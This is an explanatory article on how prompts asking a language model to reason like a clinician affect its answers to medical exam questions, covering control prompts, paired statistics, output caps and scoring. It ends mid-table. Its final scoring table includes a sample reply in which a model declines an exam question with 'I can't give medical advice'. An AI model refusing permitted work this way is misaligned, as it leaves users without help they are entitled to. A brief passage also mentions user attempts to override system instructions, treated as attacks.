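# Prompts that ask a language model to reason like a clinician, and how their effects are tested

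## What a clinician prompt is and what counts as a changed answer

A clinician prompt is an instruction, added to a medical question, that asks a language model to answer as a medical professional or reason like one. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on a large body of text to continue the text it receives. People who ask one about a symptom or an exam question often add a line like "You are an experienced physician", and guides written for doctors recommend longer instructions that lay out how to work through a case. Researchers have tested the effects of such prompts since 2022, but their results disagree, partly because both "reason like a clinician" and "a better answer" can mean several things.

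### One case under four prompts

A question in the style of a licensing exam might describe a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure who has had sudden, tearing chest pain for an hour that goes through to his back. His systolic pressure is 178 mmHg in the right arm and 140 in the left, and his electrocardiogram shows a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. What is the best next step: (A) heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, (B) CT angiography of the chest, (C) an exercise stress test, or (D) an antacid? The type of pain and the unequal pressures suggest a tear in the wall of the aorta, so the correct answer is CT angiography (B), and giving heparin (A) could kill him.

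A user might put this question to a model in any of these ways, each time asking for a single letter at the end:

| Prompt | Words added to the question | What the addition carries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | None | Nothing beyond the case itself |
| Role prompt | "You are a physician." | An identity, with a broad field and a professional tone |
| Role prompt naming a specialty | "You are an emergency physician." | A narrower field, and perhaps a habit of fearing the worst |
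| Procedure prompt | "List the possible diagnoses, rule out the dangerous ones, then choose." | A method, with no identity |

Someone who writes "reason like a clinician" asks for an identity, a field of knowledge, a method and a tone at once. A prompt can also include just one of these parts, as when an instruction to be cautious sets only a tone. *The Persona Paradox* (2026), a study of medical roles in clinical language models, accordingly varies the profession (emergency physician, nurse) separately from the style (bold, cautious). If an experimenter adds all four parts together and the score changes, the score alone cannot show which part caused the change.

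Procedure prompts can also contain facts. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, gives a sample prompt for chest pain that starts by ruling out life-threatening conditions, with acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism as examples. This is sensible for most patients with chest pain, but for the man with the torn aorta it suggests two wrong diagnoses, and heparin is a standard treatment for both. A test of such a prompt is therefore partly a test of whether its examples suit the case.

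### Where the instruction goes

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. "You are an emergency physician" is a handful of tokens, while a detailed procedure can take hundreds. Any clinician prompt lengthens the input as well as changing its meaning, so careful experiments include control prompts that add text without the medical instruction.

The input usually has two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions, typically written by the application's developer, that the user may never see. The user message is what the user types. Researchers have assigned roles in either part, according to *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), a review of the roles people give to language models, but the two parts are not equivalent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats a user's attempt to override system or developer instructions as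 a kind of attack, and reports that the model resisted such attempts 99.99% of the time in testing. A role assigned in a hospital's system prompt may therefore override a different role typed by a user.

A baseline can also include a system prompt that already tells the model how to work. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical test sets, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reused existing prompts where they could. Where those did not specify an output format, they added a short, non-medical system prompt telling the model to think step by step and how to lay out its answer. A procedure prompt adds less new instruction to such a baseline than to the bare question.

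A role given to the model ("You are a doctor") is different from a statement about the user ("I am a doctor"). Chappidi and colleagues point to duck.ai, a chat service with separate settings for the two, where users can describe themselves as a parent, a student or a professional, for example. Liu and colleagues advise clinicians to decide whether the output is for a colleague, a patient or administrative staff. Information about the reader may well change the vocabulary and level of detail, but it does not make the prompt a clinician prompt. Everyday requests mix the two ("explain this to me as one cardiologist to another"), so an effect of the audience can be mistaken for an effect of the role.

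### Why a few words could matter

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these stay fixed while it answers. If θ is the weights, q the question and c the added instruction, the model assigns probability p_θ(a | c, q) to each possible answer a. Changing the prompt changes c but not θ. Unless a clinician prompt contains medical information, it gives the model no new medical knowledge and can only change which knowledge and habits already stored in the weights the model uses.

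Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. If r stands for one such piece of reasoning, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p_θ(a | c, q) = Σ_r p_θ(r | c, q) · p_θ(a | r, c, q)

An instruction can therefore change the reasoning the model writes before its answer (the first factor) or which answer it draws from the same reasoning (the second). A procedure prompt is meant to change the first factor, while a role prompt might change either. If the model replies with only a letter and no reasoning, the prompt can only affect the answer directly.

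Early users had to ask a model for a chain of thought. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a comparison of fourteen models on medical questions, reports that doing so helped raise the medical exam scores of 2022 models from below the pass mark to the range of human candidates. Current models reason step by step without being asked, because developers trained them to. A procedure prompt therefore redirects reasoning they would have done anyway.

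*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence of what "coming into play" looks like inside a model. For each of several broad categories of disease, the paper identifies the ten internal features that best separated hospital discharge notes in that category from other notes, then counts how many of the ten became active on other kinds of text. All ten were active on the full notes, by construction. In the Qwen family of models, a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated 2.0 to 2.7 of them, notes from a neighbouring category 0.3 to 0.6, and sentences about sport or geography almost none. The experiment did not include role prompts. A role prompt is more like a bare diagnosis than a full note, so it might add little when the case is already on the page, but the features that recognise a category of disease may not be the ones that govern how a model weighs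 a decision.

### What people expect a clinician prompt to do

People commonly expect a clinician prompt to improve a model's recall of medical knowledge. Physicians' writing about medicine is more accurate on average than the general public's, so a model that continues in a physician's voice should draw on better material. *The Persona Paradox* describes the usual form of this belief, which is that a professional role makes a model more expert and safer, and that strengthening the role increases both effects.

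A rival view is that the role makes an answer sound more like a doctor's but leaves its substance unchanged, so it is right about as often as before. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes expert roles as making recommendations more structured, but also adding terminology, hedging and sometimes needless detail.

The role might instead change the model's caution, meaning how readily it recommends a scan, a referral or an ambulance. Emergency physicians look for the worst explanation first, and a model imitating one may do the same whether or not the patient is ill. The chest pain case could not distinguish greater caution from better recall, because either would lead the model to choose the scan. To tell them apart, a test must include cases in which the alarming answer is wrong.

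Finally, the prompt may have little or no effect. A question full of blood pressures and electrocardiograms is already clearly medical, and a model that reasons unprompted may gain nothing from an instruction to reason. Chappidi and colleagues describe the evidence that roles improve performance as mixed. The four expectations are partly compatible, since a prompt could change the style of every answer and the caution of some without affecting accuracy.

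### Four outcomes to keep apart

The simplest outcome is the chosen answer, the letter or label the model settles on. The share of questions on which it differs between two prompts is the flip rate. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is a separate matter. Suppose that adding a role to 1,000 questions turns 60 wrong answers into right ones and 60 right answers into wrong ones, and moves another 40 from one wrong option to a different wrong option. The flip rate is 16%, and accuracy has not moved at all. A researcher who reports only accuracy would call the prompt inert, which would be small comfort to the 60 patients whose answers got worse. (Some flips also occur when the same prompt runs twice, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random.)

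A model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, or a researcher can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Researchers often can't get those probabilities. Nananukul and Kejriwal had to drop one family of tests because neither the closed models in their comparison nor the services through which they ran the others reveal token probabilities. Researchers can instead repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. Liu and colleagues suggest three to five runs, and in their example the model rates a heart failure patient's risk of readmission as "high" in four runs out of five. These measures need not change together, since an instruction to sound bold could raise the stated percentage without changing the answers or their agreement across runs.

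Users notice the wording of the explanation first, but it is a poor guide to the other outcomes. Nananukul and Kejriwal print the answers that a smaller and a larger Qwen model gave to the same question under the same prompt. Both explanations are fluent, confident, and similar in length and form, but they differ on one anatomical fact that determines which answer is correct.

### The test sets and current scores

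Most experiments on clinician prompts use a few public sets of questions. MedQA takes its questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and each describes a patient and asks about diagnosis or management. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and mostly tests single facts across 21 subjects. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a published study and answers the study's research question with yes, no or maybe. Different parts of a clinician prompt therefore suit different sets. The instruction "List a differential diagnosis" suits MedQA, but it is less suited to a one-line anatomy question and hardly applies to PubMedQA, where there is no patient to diagnose.

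In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran their fourteen models on these three sets and on MedBullets, a newer collection of board-preparation cases. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
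| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Human experts | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | – |

Every model received the same prompt, so these figures provide a baseline but no evidence about the effects of prompts. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that same month. MedQA in particular has little room left to show improvement. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on it, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Becker's Hospital Review*, so a clinician prompt could not raise that model's score.

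The answer format also affects accuracy. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices and had the models reply in their own words, mean accuracy across twelve of the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on the same questions, excluding PubMedQA, where hiding the choices changes little. An experimenter who changes the answer format along with the role could easily mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the role.

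Two other multiple-choice sources are common. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam in dozens of subjects, and researchers extract the medical ones; *MedLA* (2025), for instance, uses them alongside MedQA as a medical examination set. MedXpertQA, which is meant to be harder, has 4,460 questions from 17 specialties, some with images. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) assembled it and had experts review the questions over several rounds. In *Medmarks*, 61 models averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, against 78% on MedQA. Many of those models are small and none are from late 2026, so the average shows how much harder the set is but is a poor guide to what the best models can now do.

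HealthBench, published by OpenAI in 2025, tests models on realistic health conversations. A second model grades each reply against physician-written criteria rather than by an answer letter. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists communication, completeness and appropriate escalation among the qualities assessed, alongside accuracy and safety. A role prompt that changed only a reply's wording could therefore raise or lower its score. GPT-OSS 120B gets nine in ten MedQA questions right but scores 57.6% on HealthBench, according to OpenAI, which also reports 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

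OpenAI reports newer models' scores on a separate set, HealthBench Professional. At launch, its *GPT-6 Astra* page listed scores of 63.4% for Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Later in September, OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in Astra's system card because of a misconfigured test, so Astra's launch score is best treated as approximate. All three scores are adjusted for reply length. This matters for clinician prompts because a role that makes a model write more also gives it more chances to meet a grader's criteria.

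## Separating the instruction from the extra text it adds

A clinician prompt changes the meaning of the input, but it also makes the input longer, and often the output too. If accuracy rises by two points after someone adds 400 tokens of clinical procedure to a question, the cause may be the procedure, the longer answer, the tidy headings, or simply any change to the input. Researchers call this mixing of possible causes a confound. Drug trials have the same problem because taking any pill can change how a patient feels, so researchers compare the drug with a placebo that lacks only the active ingredient. A clinician prompt changes several things at once, so a single placebo can't isolate the effect of each.

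### From no instruction to the full prompt

Experimenters should first compare the clinician prompt with the baseline prompt. This measures the total effect of the added text, whatever causes it, and a user deciding whether to include the text needs to know little more. Experimenters should also run the baseline twice, because they can claim an effect only if the clinician prompt changes more answers than repeating the baseline does.

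A stronger control adds arbitrary text to the prompt. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "This is a sentence." to medical questions. If a role prompt changes accuracy no more than a sentence like that does, the model is probably reacting as it would to any change in its input. But a four-word sentence is too short to serve as a control for a 400-token procedure.

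A length-matched control made of irrelevant text can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the extra text. It has as many tokens as the clinician prompt, and ideally the same headings and bullet points, but is about something like stocking a supply cupboard. If the clinician prompt beats this control, neither length nor layout can be the reason.

Unlike irrelevant text, a procedure prompt gives the model useful advice, some of which has nothing to do with medicine ("read every detail", "check your answer before you commit"). A generic instruction of equal length gives only that non-medical advice. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of control in tests of whether models infer connections that are not in the data. The real prompt warned against inferring false correlations. Two reminders of roughly equal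 length told the model only to format its answer properly and either to consider both groups or to read the scenario carefully. Both reminders changed the model's internal features for structure and for following instructions, but only the warning substantially increased the features for analytical and causal reasoning. Without the reminders, researchers would have attributed all of the change to the warning.

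A single generic control prompt may also happen to work unusually well or badly because of its wording. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), a study of persuasive writing, reduced this risk by padding a generic prompt until it was longer than the average real prompt, having GPT-5 write five paraphrases, and testing all six versions.

A mismatched role gives the model an expert identity and technical detail from the wrong field. For example, a cardiology question might follow a description of how an earthquake engineer works. This tests whether any expert role would do. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* compares roles that suit the case with roles that conflict with it. A stricter variant keeps the right field but makes the content false. In tests of whether small models can repair their own code, *Form, Not Content?* (2026) kept the prompt's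 layout fixed and changed only whether its description of the error was true, although token counts still differed. A medical version might replace the danger signs in a chest pain procedure with those of a sprained ankle and leave the other wording unchanged.

With accuracy under each prompt in hand, the contrasts are subtractions:

| Subtraction | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Real − baseline | The total effect of adding the clinician prompt |
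| Irrelevant − baseline | The effect of length and layout |
| Generic − irrelevant | The effect of general advice to work carefully |
| Real − generic | The effect of the domain content |
| Real − mismatched | The effect of the domain's fit to the question |

If A stands for accuracy, the total splits into parts:

A(real) − A(baseline) = [A(irrelevant) − A(baseline)] + [A(generic) − A(irrelevant)] + [A(real) − A(generic)]

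This always holds arithmetically because the middle terms cancel. But the names of the parts are right only if each text differs from the next solely in the way the name describes, and if the parts do not depend on each other. General advice might, for example, help more when medical content accompanies it.

Each prompt also needs a fresh conversation. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients for treatment, then asked again with one extra sentence about the patients' backgrounds. The model could see its earlier answer in one arm but not the other. Although the wording was the same, the extra sentence shifted the answers by reliably different amounts in the two arms for 16 of 32 combinations of model and background, sometimes in opposite directions. An experimenter who tries the baseline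 prompt and then the clinician prompt in a single chat therefore cannot separate the effect of the clinician prompt from the model's response to its own first answer.

### Writing a text that matches only in length

The most careful length-matched control in this literature comes from outside medicine. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, studied "skills", files of instructions that users prepend to a recurring kind of task. Huang had a model write one skill each for cleaning tables, querying databases, running statistical tests and formatting reports. Each skill contained a procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Adding a skill and its wrapper raised the mean input from 287 tokens to 1,293.

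For each skill, Huang then wrote a "Length-Control" text about setting up office supplies. It had the same opening and closing markers and style of headings as the real skill, its own procedures, examples and notes, and a length in tokens within 1% of the skill's. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so texts that match in length for one family may not match for another. Huang chose coherent advice over random strings because gibberish might distract a model in ways that no real prompt would. Huang calls the text a control rather than a harmless placebo because irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does.

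Nine model configurations attempted 56 tasks three times under each condition, and the majority result counted. They passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the office-supply text. The real skill beat the office-supply text by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +3.4. The test therefore detected no benefit from the data-science content and no harm from the extra length. An interval this wide can rule out a moderate average effect but not a small one.

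On data cleaning, the real skill lowered the pass rate from 57.1% to 50.8%, and the office-supply control text lowered it to 52.4%. Each figure is based on 126 outcomes, so the two drops differ by only two outcomes. Huang found cases where the skill's general rules had overridden the task. In one, a user wanted missing ages replaced by the median, the skill recommended copying the previous value, and the model followed the skill. Conflicting advice surely caused some of the failures, but most of the drop also appeared with the office-supply text, which contains no rule about missing ages.

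A control for a clinician prompt could be built the same way. If the real prompt has eight numbered steps in the system prompt, the control should too, but on a subject like shelving library books. The experimenter should measure length in tokens rather than words, because rare medical terms tend to split into several tokens each. The control must also contain no disguised reasoning advice. For example, "Check each shelf twice before moving on" might help the model because it resembles "check your answer".

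### Five prompts on 400 medical questions

Kassis (2026) ran most of these controls in *Scientific Agents*, on a question set that includes medical questions. The paper evaluates a public library of 503 professional profiles, which are long documents meant to make a model reason like a given kind of scientist, engineer or doctor. A typical profile has about 2,500 words, or very roughly 4,800 tokens, under ten headings, from "Mindset and first principles" to "Definition of done". The model was Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low reasoning setting, without tools. Only the system prompt varied.

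The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant." The role prompt was the opening sentence of the matching profile, such as "You are an experienced neurologist" followed by a list of subfields. The generic text was a guide to scientific rigour with the same ten headings, which named no field's tools or standards. The mismatched role was a complete profile from another domain, and the real prompt was the complete matching profile. On 400 questions from MedXpertQA, the results were:

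| System prompt | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 267 | 66.8 | 576 |
| Role prompt | 261 | 65.2 | 653 |
| Generic guide | 270 | 67.5 | 1,148 |
| Mismatched profile | 263 | 65.8 | 914 |
| Full matching profile | 258 | 64.5 | 936 |

The full profile scored lowest, with nine fewer correct answers than the baseline. The generic guide gained three over the baseline, and the profile scored twelve below the guide. The mismatched profile scored four below the baseline, a loss attributable to carrying any long profile, and the matching profile lost five more. Nothing here suggests that medical content helped. All three long prompts lengthened the output, but the matching profile added only slightly more tokens (360) than the mismatched one (338), so the extra length had little to do with medicine. The profile also tripled the cost per question,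 from 0.24 to 0.71 cents.

For each question, Kassis chose as the mismatch the profile from another domain that was closest in size to the matching one. The median difference was 0.05% and the largest 10.2%, measured in bytes rather than tokens. Cardiology questions were paired with an earthquake engineer and neurology questions with a quantum-computing scientist, but questions on blood disorders were paired with a regenerative medicine scientist, whose field is related. The generic guide was one fixed text, within 10% of the median profile's size but not adjusted to each question, and it opens by calling the model an experienced research scientist. Subtracting generic from real therefore compares a medical identity and method with a general scientific identity and method, rather than medical content with none. The design also lacks an irrelevant text like Huang's.

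The matches were often loose. Only 165 of the 400 questions had a profile for their specialty, and 180 were assigned to a general "physician-scientist". The loss against the baseline was 4.2 points on questions with a specialist profile and 0.9 on the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if poor matching had hidden a benefit. However, neither loss is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the two groups cover different diseases.

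Results on the other test sets were similar. Over nine sets of text questions, from chemistry to laboratory protocols, the full profile scored an average of 0.6 points below the baseline, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It scored 0.5 points below the role prompt, 0.9 below the generic guide and 0.3 below the mismatched profile. Kassis works for the company that publishes the profiles, so the result runs against the author's interest. However, outsiders cannot rerun the evaluation because its code and raw outputs are private.

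Results on one of these sets, SuperGPQA, which consists of hard graduate-level questions, would have been badly misleading without controls. On the first attempt, service errors caused 27.9% of calls with the short baseline to fail, against 1.2% with the full profile. If failures count as wrong answers, the profile scored 71.6% and the baseline 54.0%, an apparent gain of 17.6 points from professional expertise. But the generic guide scored 72.2% and the mismatched profile 71.9%. Calls with long prompts failed less often, for reasons Kassis could not determine. After retries, the profile's gain over the baseline fell to 0.8 points.

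### Six wins and eighteen losses

The largest contrast on the medical questions is between the full profile and the generic guide, with accuracy 3.0 points lower under the profile. Judging whether chance could produce this gap requires comparing results on individual questions as well as the two percentages. The model answered every question under both prompts. It was right under both on 252 questions and wrong under both on 124. The remaining 24 are discordant pairs, questions it answered correctly under only one of the prompts. It got 6 of these right under the profile and the other 18 right under the generic guide.

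If the two prompts were equally good, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of six or fewer heads in 24 tosses is

[C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0113

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads. An equally lopsided result in the profile's favour would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, about 0.023. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The 376 questions with the same outcome under both prompts do not enter it at all.

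The profile did significantly worse than the guide at the usual threshold of 0.05. But Kassis compared the profile with four other prompts, and if none of the prompts differed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by four, the next smallest by three, and so on, without letting any adjusted value fall below the one before it.

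| Full profile against | Wins | Losses | Exact p | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic guide | 6 | 18 | 0.023 | 0.091 |
| Baseline | 13 | 22 | 0.18 | 0.526 |
| Mismatched profile | 10 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.849 |
| Role prompt | 15 | 18 | 0.73 | 0.849 |

After correction for the four comparisons, none is statistically significant. Kassis also reports a 95% confidence interval of −5.1 to −1.2 points for the profile against the guide, which excludes zero. These results are compatible because the interval, like the uncorrected p-value of 0.023, treats this comparison as the only one. An interval that allows for all four comparisons is wider. With a simple normal approximation, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about −5.4 to −0.6, and the adjusted one from −6.0 to just above zero.

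The intervals also depend on the method of resampling. Kassis computed them for this set by repeatedly drawing whole body systems (heart, skin, nerves and so on) at random, because answers to questions about one system may be right or wrong together. With only twelve systems, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For the comparison with the baseline, it gave an interval of −4.5 to −0.3, which excludes zero although even the uncorrected p-value is 0.18. When Kassis resampled questions within each body system instead, the interval ran from −5.0 to +0.5.

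In climate science, the full profile beat the generic guide by 11 discordant pairs to 2, with a corrected p-value of 0.090. The result for the medical questions is almost exactly as strong but points in the opposite direction. A writer could therefore support either conclusion by choosing which uncorrected result to report after seeing the data.

### How many questions a one-point effect needs

Failing to find an effect is weak evidence of its absence if the test was too small to find it. For a paired comparison, the number of questions needed is approximately

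n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the true difference in accuracy. The two constants correspond to a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). On the medical questions, 35 of 400 pairs were discordant between profile and baseline, or about 9%. To detect a change of one percentage point, an experiment would therefore need 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.01², which is about 7,000 questions. All of MedXpertQA has 4,460. Correcting for four comparisons raises the requirement to about 10,000.

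By the same formula, a test with 400 questions can reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. It would usually miss a two-point gain or loss from a clinician prompt, which is equivalent to 20 patients in every 1,000. Testing both prompts on the same questions still greatly reduces the number needed. At this level of accuracy, detecting a one-point difference with a separate set of questions for each prompt would take about 35,000 questions per prompt.

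Many discordant pairs may come from variation between runs rather than from the prompts. Kassis ran 280 of the SuperGPQA questions three times, and two runs of the same baseline prompt disagreed about 7.4% of the time on whether the answer was right. Between the baseline and the full profile, 6.5% of the pairs on the whole set were discordant. Replacing a one-line prompt with a document of several thousand tokens therefore changed the results about as much as rerunning the baseline did. Running each question several times and averaging would remove much of this noise, and may be the easiest improvement when the number of questions is fixed. Kassis completed only one run per prompt on the medical questions.

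### Capping the output

The controls so far deal with the length of the input, which the experimenter chooses. Output length is harder to control, because the model determines it after reading the prompt. The experimenter can set a cap, a maximum number of tokens after which the service cuts the answer off, but this can lower measured accuracy even though the model's ability hasn't changed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this for a task that takes several steps of working. With a cap of 64 tokens, the model finished no answers. At 256 tokens, the cap cut off 59.2% of the answers and accuracy was 51.55%, while at 512 tokens it cut off 3.0% and accuracy was 92.04%.

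*The Coupling Tax* (2026) puts this in a formula. If ρ is the share of answers that hit the cap, α_c the accuracy of complete answers and α_t the accuracy of truncated ones, then

accuracy = (1 − ρ) · α_c + ρ · α_t

On grade-school mathematics with a cap of 512 tokens, α_c was 99.0% and α_t was 31.8%. Suppose that a baseline prompt left 5% of answers truncated and a wordier clinician prompt 20%, with everything else equal. Accuracy would fall from 95.6% to 85.6%, and the ten lost points would come entirely from the cap. (Part of the gap between α_c and α_t reflects difficulty, since harder questions take longer to work through and so hit the cap more often.)

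Kassis encountered this problem. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools and many steps, the model solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with the full profile. Each attempt had a budget of time and tokens, which the profile used up faster because the harness resent all of it at every step. The model ran out of budget on 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and on 61 with the baseline. In the first of the three runs, the solve rates among attempts that finished were nearly identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%. This suggests that the reasoning was equally good but does not prove it, because the prompts also affected which attempts finished.

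A model can give shorter answers with little loss of accuracy if it can plan for the shorter length. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a hard cap of 2,048 tokens cut a small model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the limit. Versions trained to be concise used about as many tokens as the capped model and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. An experimenter who wants outputs of equal length should therefore ask for brevity, set a generous cap, and report the share of truncated answers for every prompt.

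### Tokens with no content

Extra tokens may help even when they carry no information. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. Researchers test this by replacing the written reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and found no benefit. A year later, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small models could learn to use such filler, but only after training designed for the purpose. Newer and larger models can use it without that training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), which recounts this history, cites a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

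Brauer and colleagues ran their own experiments on two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences did roughly ten percentage points worse on the Mozart type of question. To check that the model was using the filler positions to work out its answer, they copied its internal state at those positions from one problem into another. The answer to the second problem moved towards the first problem's answer, and sometimes switched to it.

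Filler is unlikely to explain the effect of a clinician prompt in most experiments. The gains appeared only when the filler stood between the question and the answer, whereas a role in the system prompt comes before the question. The models in these tests also had to answer without written reasoning, while a model that reasons at length already produces many extra tokens. Filler is most likely to be the explanation when the prompt follows the question and the model must reply with a single letter. Results on multiple-choice questions are also less consistent. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) added filler to general-knowledge and science exams, and the best type and amount differed between models. One version of Qwen gained much less than the other models, and more than 64 copies of a padding token made most models perform much worse. A length-matched control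 should therefore go in the same position as the clinician prompt, and results with it on one model may not apply to another.

### Adjusting for output length

Many researchers let the outputs vary in length and correct for it afterwards with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of the prompt among answers of equal length. Such corrections can be large. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested an automatic checker on medical answers written by different models and found that it was more likely to miss errors in longer answers. Adding the logarithm of answer length to the regression shrank the coefficient for one model from 0.306 to 0.174 and for another from −0.526 to −0.332. Lavrenko's *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) tested medical prompts that repeat an instruction and found that adjusting for length removed most of one small effect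 on wording.

The part of a clinician prompt's effect that disappears when output length is held constant can still be a real effect of the prompt, because longer reasoning may be how the prompt works. An instruction to list the possible diagnoses before choosing makes the answer longer by design. Output length is then a mediator, a step on the path from the instruction to the answer, and holding it constant removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

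Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right when it reasons briefly and 80% when it reasons at length, whatever the prompt. It reasons at length on 20% of questions with the baseline prompt and on 80% with the clinician prompt. The clinician prompt therefore raises accuracy from 72% to 78%, or 60 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. But the two prompts are equally accurate when answers of the same length are compared, so a regression that controls for length would estimate the prompt's effect as zero. Zero is the correct estimate of how much the prompt would help if it could not change how much the model writes. A hospital deciding whether to use the prompt needs the total effect, which includes the gain from longer reasoning.

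Extra reasoning text can raise a model's accuracy. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested several models on 9,733 medical questions with their reasoning switched on and off. In English, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B from 64.3% to 71.8%, but Gemma-4-31B only from 77.1% to 78.7%. More text does not always help. A small model trained only on English reasoning wrote a median of more than 11,000 tokens per Swedish question, left over half of its answers unfinished, and got 14.5% right.

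Adjusting for answer length can also create a false effect, because models tend to write longer answers to hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% answered correctly, and half are hard, with 50% answered correctly, and the clinician prompt changes none of the model's final answers. With the baseline prompt, the model writes long answers only to the hard questions. With the clinician prompt, it writes long answers to all of them. Among long answers, the baseline therefore scores 50% and the clinician prompt 70%. The 20-point advantage appears only because the comparison sets hard questions against a mix of hard and easy ones.

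Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) drew many answers to each question and compared their length with the usual length of a correct answer to that question. Length mattered little for easy questions, which the models got right anyway, and for the hardest, which they got wrong anyway. On questions the models solved some of the time, accuracy was highest for answers near or slightly below that length and fell as answers got shorter or longer. A clinician prompt that adds 300 tokens of reasoning could therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, and a single coefficient for length would miss both effects.

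Manipulating length directly is better than adjusting for it, but an instruction about length can also change what an answer says. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) told two models to give concise, default or detailed answers to clinical cases. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose. The paper notes that the instruction changed the answers' content as well as their length, so the slope of score against length reflects both. It applies the resulting correction to ten models only as a sensitivity check.

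The two factors in the previous section's equation can be separated more cleanly by swapping reasoning between prompts. A researcher could save the reasoning a model writes under the clinician prompt, place it after the baseline prompt, and let the model answer, then do the reverse. If accuracy depends on which reasoning the model is given, the clinician prompt works by changing what the model writes before it answers. If accuracy depends on which prompt the model is given, the model is drawing different conclusions from the same reasoning. Shortening the saved reasoning while keeping its findings and diagnoses would then show whether length matters apart from content.

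## How scoring can create or hide an effect

The controls in the previous section all compare accuracies, which depend on how a scoring program marks each reply right or wrong. The program must find the chosen letter in the reply and needs a rule for replies that contain none. A clinician prompt often changes how a model phrases its replies, so it can change the score even if the model's answers stay the same.

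For the man with the torn aorta, CT angiography (B) is correct and heparin (A) could be fatal. The table shows six replies a model might give and how three scorers would mark them. One scorer takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, another takes the last, and the third is a person who reads the reply.

| Reply | First letter | Last letter | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B" | Right | Right | Right |
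| "A tear in the aorta is likely, so B." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "He needs CT angiography now." | Unreadable | Unreadable | Right |
| "B. I would not give heparin (A)." | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "I can't give medical advice. Call an ambulance." | Unreadable | Unreadable | No choice |
| "Heparin (A) is the usual treatment for" (cut off) | Wrong | Wrong | No choice |

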